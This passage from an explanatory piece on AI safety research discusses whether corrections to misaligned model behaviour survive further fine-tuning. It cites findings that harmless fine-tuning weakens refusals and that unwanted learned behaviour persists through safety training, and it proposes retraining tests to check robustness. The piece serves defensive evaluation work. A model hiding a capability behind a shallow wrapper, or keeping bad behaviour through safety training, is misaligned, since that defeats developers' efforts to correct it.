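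Finally, a reliable correction should survive a little further training. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on even small amounts of harmless data weakened a model's refusals. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found are one reason this can happen, since a small change may be enough to expose the ability underneath. Unwanted behaviour learned in earlier training can also persist through later safety training.

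A practical test is to fine-tune the corrected model briefly on unrelated, harmless data and then repeat the t-only tests. If the old behaviour returns, the correction is too fragile for a model that people will continue to train. A harsher test is to add a few examples of the old behaviour to that data. This requires a comparison model that never had the problem, because a capable model may quickly learn bad behaviour from direct examples anyway. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
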